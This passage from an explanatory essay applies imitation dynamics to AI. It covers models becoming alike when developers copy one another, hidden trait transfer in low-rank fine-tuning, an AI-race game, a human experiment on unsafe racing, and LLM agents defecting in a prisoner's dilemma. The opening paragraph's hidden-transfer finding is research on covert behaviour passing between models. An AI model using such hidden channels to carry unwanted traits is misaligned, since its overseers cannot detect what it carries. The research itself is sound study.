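The effect may also depend on the training method. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to low-rank fine-tuning, which saves computing resources by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. Vo and colleagues report that the effect disappeared in that paper's experiments when training changed all the weights. Many developers use low-rank fine-tuning, so hidden transfer could still be common among fine-tuned models.

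### Does copying make models more alike?

If everyone copies the leader, variety falls quickly. Suppose ten approaches are equally common, so two randomly chosen developers have a 10% chance of using the same one. If half the developers using each of the other nine then switch to the leading approach, that chance rises to 32.5%.

Similarity matters when people use one model to check another. Suppose three models each answer 10% of questions wrongly. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If they are exact copies, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, the same as one model alone. In practice, the error rate for copied models will usually be between these two figures.

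Data on published models fit this prediction. In Lambert and Brand's count, 69% of new derivatives come from Qwen models, so in about 48% of random pairs, both models have a Qwen ancestor. Laufer and colleagues also found that models derived from the same parent tend to change in similar ways.

Models from different firms can still behave very differently. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, had five commercial language models play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each against a copy of itself. They multiplied the payoffs by ten factors ranging from 0.01 to 1,000. At 0.01, xAI's Grok 4.20 cooperated 27% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite 79%. In six of the ten pairs of models, cooperation rates were negatively correlated across the ten factors. Copying may therefore reduce variety much more within a family of models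 than between firms, although behavior in one game is only indirect evidence about errors in other tasks.

The theory also predicts that copying can preserve a mixture of approaches, rather than leading to uniformity, if an approach does better when it is rare, as a model that serves a neglected group of users might.

### When one developer's success harms another

Copying can also spread behavior that leaves everyone worse off, as it did in the Cournot markets. *To Regulate or Not* (Han, Moniz Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts, 2020) applied this idea to an AI race. Two developers compete for a large prize, and each can work safely or unsafely. Unsafe work is $s$ times as fast, but with probability $p$ it ends in a disaster and the developer loses everything.

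If the prize is so large that we can ignore other costs and benefits, a simple version has these payoffs per unit of time, where two safe developers share a payoff of 1:

| | Other developer is safe | Other developer is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff to a safe developer | $\tfrac12$ | 0 |
| Payoff to an unsafe developer | $(1-p)s$ | $\tfrac12(1-p)s$ |

Suppose unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work and $p$ is one half. An unsafe developer then gets a payoff of 0.75 against a safe one and 0.375 against another unsafe one. Unsafe work always has a higher payoff than safe work, so the replicator dynamics lead every developer to adopt it, and the average payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.375.

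The outcome depends on the risk:

| Probability of disaster | What copying leads to |
|---|---|
| Below 33% | Everyone is unsafe, and everyone earns more that way |
| 33% to 67% | Everyone is unsafe, although everyone would earn more by being safe |
| 67% to 78% | Either outcome is stable, and unsafe work is risk-dominant |
| Above 78% | Either outcome is stable, and safe work is risk-dominant |

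In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a related game in pairs. In each round, a participant's company moved one step by working safely or 1.5 steps by working unsafely. Unsafe work also earned more in that round. After the fifth round, the race had a 20% chance of ending each round. The company that was ahead at the end won 100 units, but it could then suffer a setback and lose all its earnings. The risk of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which it had worked unsafely, up to a maximum that differed between treatments.

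| Maximum risk | Expected earnings if both are always safe | If both are always unsafe | Unsafe choices, from round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 56.4% |

People chose unsafe work more than half the time, even where they would have earned far more if both had stayed safe. The results supported neither of the main hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance. Unsafe choices were about as common at a maximum risk of 90% as at 60%, and people's attitudes to risk did not predict what they chose. The researchers later added a treatment with a maximum risk of 10%, where unsafe choices were significantly more common.

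### Did the participants copy?

Fernández Domingos and Han compared these results with a population of 100 agents who copy one another under the Fermi rule. The agents have four strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and two that copy the opponent's previous action, one starting safe and the other unsafe. With strong selection ($\beta = 2$), the model predicts almost no unsafe work at a maximum risk of 90%, but the observed rate was 56%. The model fit best with $\beta = 0.01$ and agents experimenting in 5% of revisions.

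That value of $\beta$ is less extreme than it looks, because payoffs in this game are large. Suppose the maximum risk is 10%, and half the agents are always safe while the other half are always unsafe. The unsafe agents earn about 85 and the safe ones about 32, so a safe agent who meets an unsafe one copies it with probability 63%. With $\beta = 2$, it would almost certainly copy.

But the fit is weak evidence that people copy. If the four strategies were equally common, exactly half of all choices would be unsafe, because swapping the labels "safe" and "unsafe" gives the same four strategies. Weak selection and frequent experimentation keep the model close to that even mixture, and the observed share of unsafe choices is also not far from one half. Participants also played only one race each, so they had no chance to copy a strategy from another pair.

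Within a race, participants were more likely to work unsafely after their opponent had done so. The odds were about 2.4 times as high in one of the simpler estimates. The evidence is exploratory, and the effect was smaller and just short of significance ($p = 0.057$) in a model with a separate baseline for each pair.

This pattern could reflect copying or reciprocity. The two explanations predict different behavior after a round in which a participant worked unsafely and the opponent worked safely. The participant earned more than the opponent, so someone who copies better performers would have no reason to change. Yet the fullest estimates imply that the odds of working unsafely again were only about a third as high as when both had just worked unsafely, which fits reciprocity better.

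The claim in the paper's title has weaker support. After both players had worked safely, the one behind was more likely to switch to unsafe work, but this effect was significant in one specification ($p = 0.048$) and not in another ($p = 0.113$). After both had worked unsafely, the estimated effect was reversed, with the player ahead slightly more likely to continue working unsafely.

The experiment also leaves out harm to the public. Only a winner could suffer a setback, so falling behind protected a participant from the consequences of unsafe work. In an actual race, a losing developer could also cause an accident, and the accident could harm people outside the race.

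### AI agents as copiers

AI agents may themselves decide whose behavior to copy. If they follow the Fermi rule, scaling up all payoffs has the same effect as raising $\beta$, and it can change how much time a small population spends in each strategy.

Han and colleagues compared their five language models with a Fermi population of 100 agents and $\beta = 0.1$. The agents could use four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, copy the partner's last move, or keep an action after a good result and change it after a bad one. Han and colleagues classified each of the language models' ten-round records by the strategy it most resembled.

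| Payoffs multiplied by | Always defect, Fermi population | Closest to always defecting, language models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 26.7% | 43.6% |
| 0.25 | 44.6% | 26.6% |
| 1 | 60.6% | 27.7% |
| 10 | 96.9% | 27.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 28.3% |

The Fermi population defects more as the stakes rise, because larger payoff differences make agents copy defectors more reliably. On average, the language models defect less as the stakes rise, but nearly all of the drop occurs below a multiplier of 0.25 and comes from only two of the five models. Between the smallest and largest stakes, the defection rate fell from 46% to 18% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Nano and from 67% to 9% for Grok, while it rose slightly for the other three.

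This doesn't refute the Fermi rule, because the language models never had a chance to copy a more successful player. Han and colleagues call the comparison descriptive for this reason. The experiment does show that the models react to the size of the numbers even when the incentives stay the same. Grok's cooperation rate ranged from 27% to 91% across the ten scales. If language models are equally sensitive when they choose whom to copy, a value of $\beta$ measured at one scale won't predict their behavior at another, even after converting the units.

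The models' moves also depended more on their own previous move than on their partner's, and Qwen became slightly less likely to cooperate after its partner had cooperated. To test whether such agents copy more successful ones, an experimenter would have to show them another agent's strategy and payoff, vary the gap between that payoff and their own, and repeat the test at several scales.
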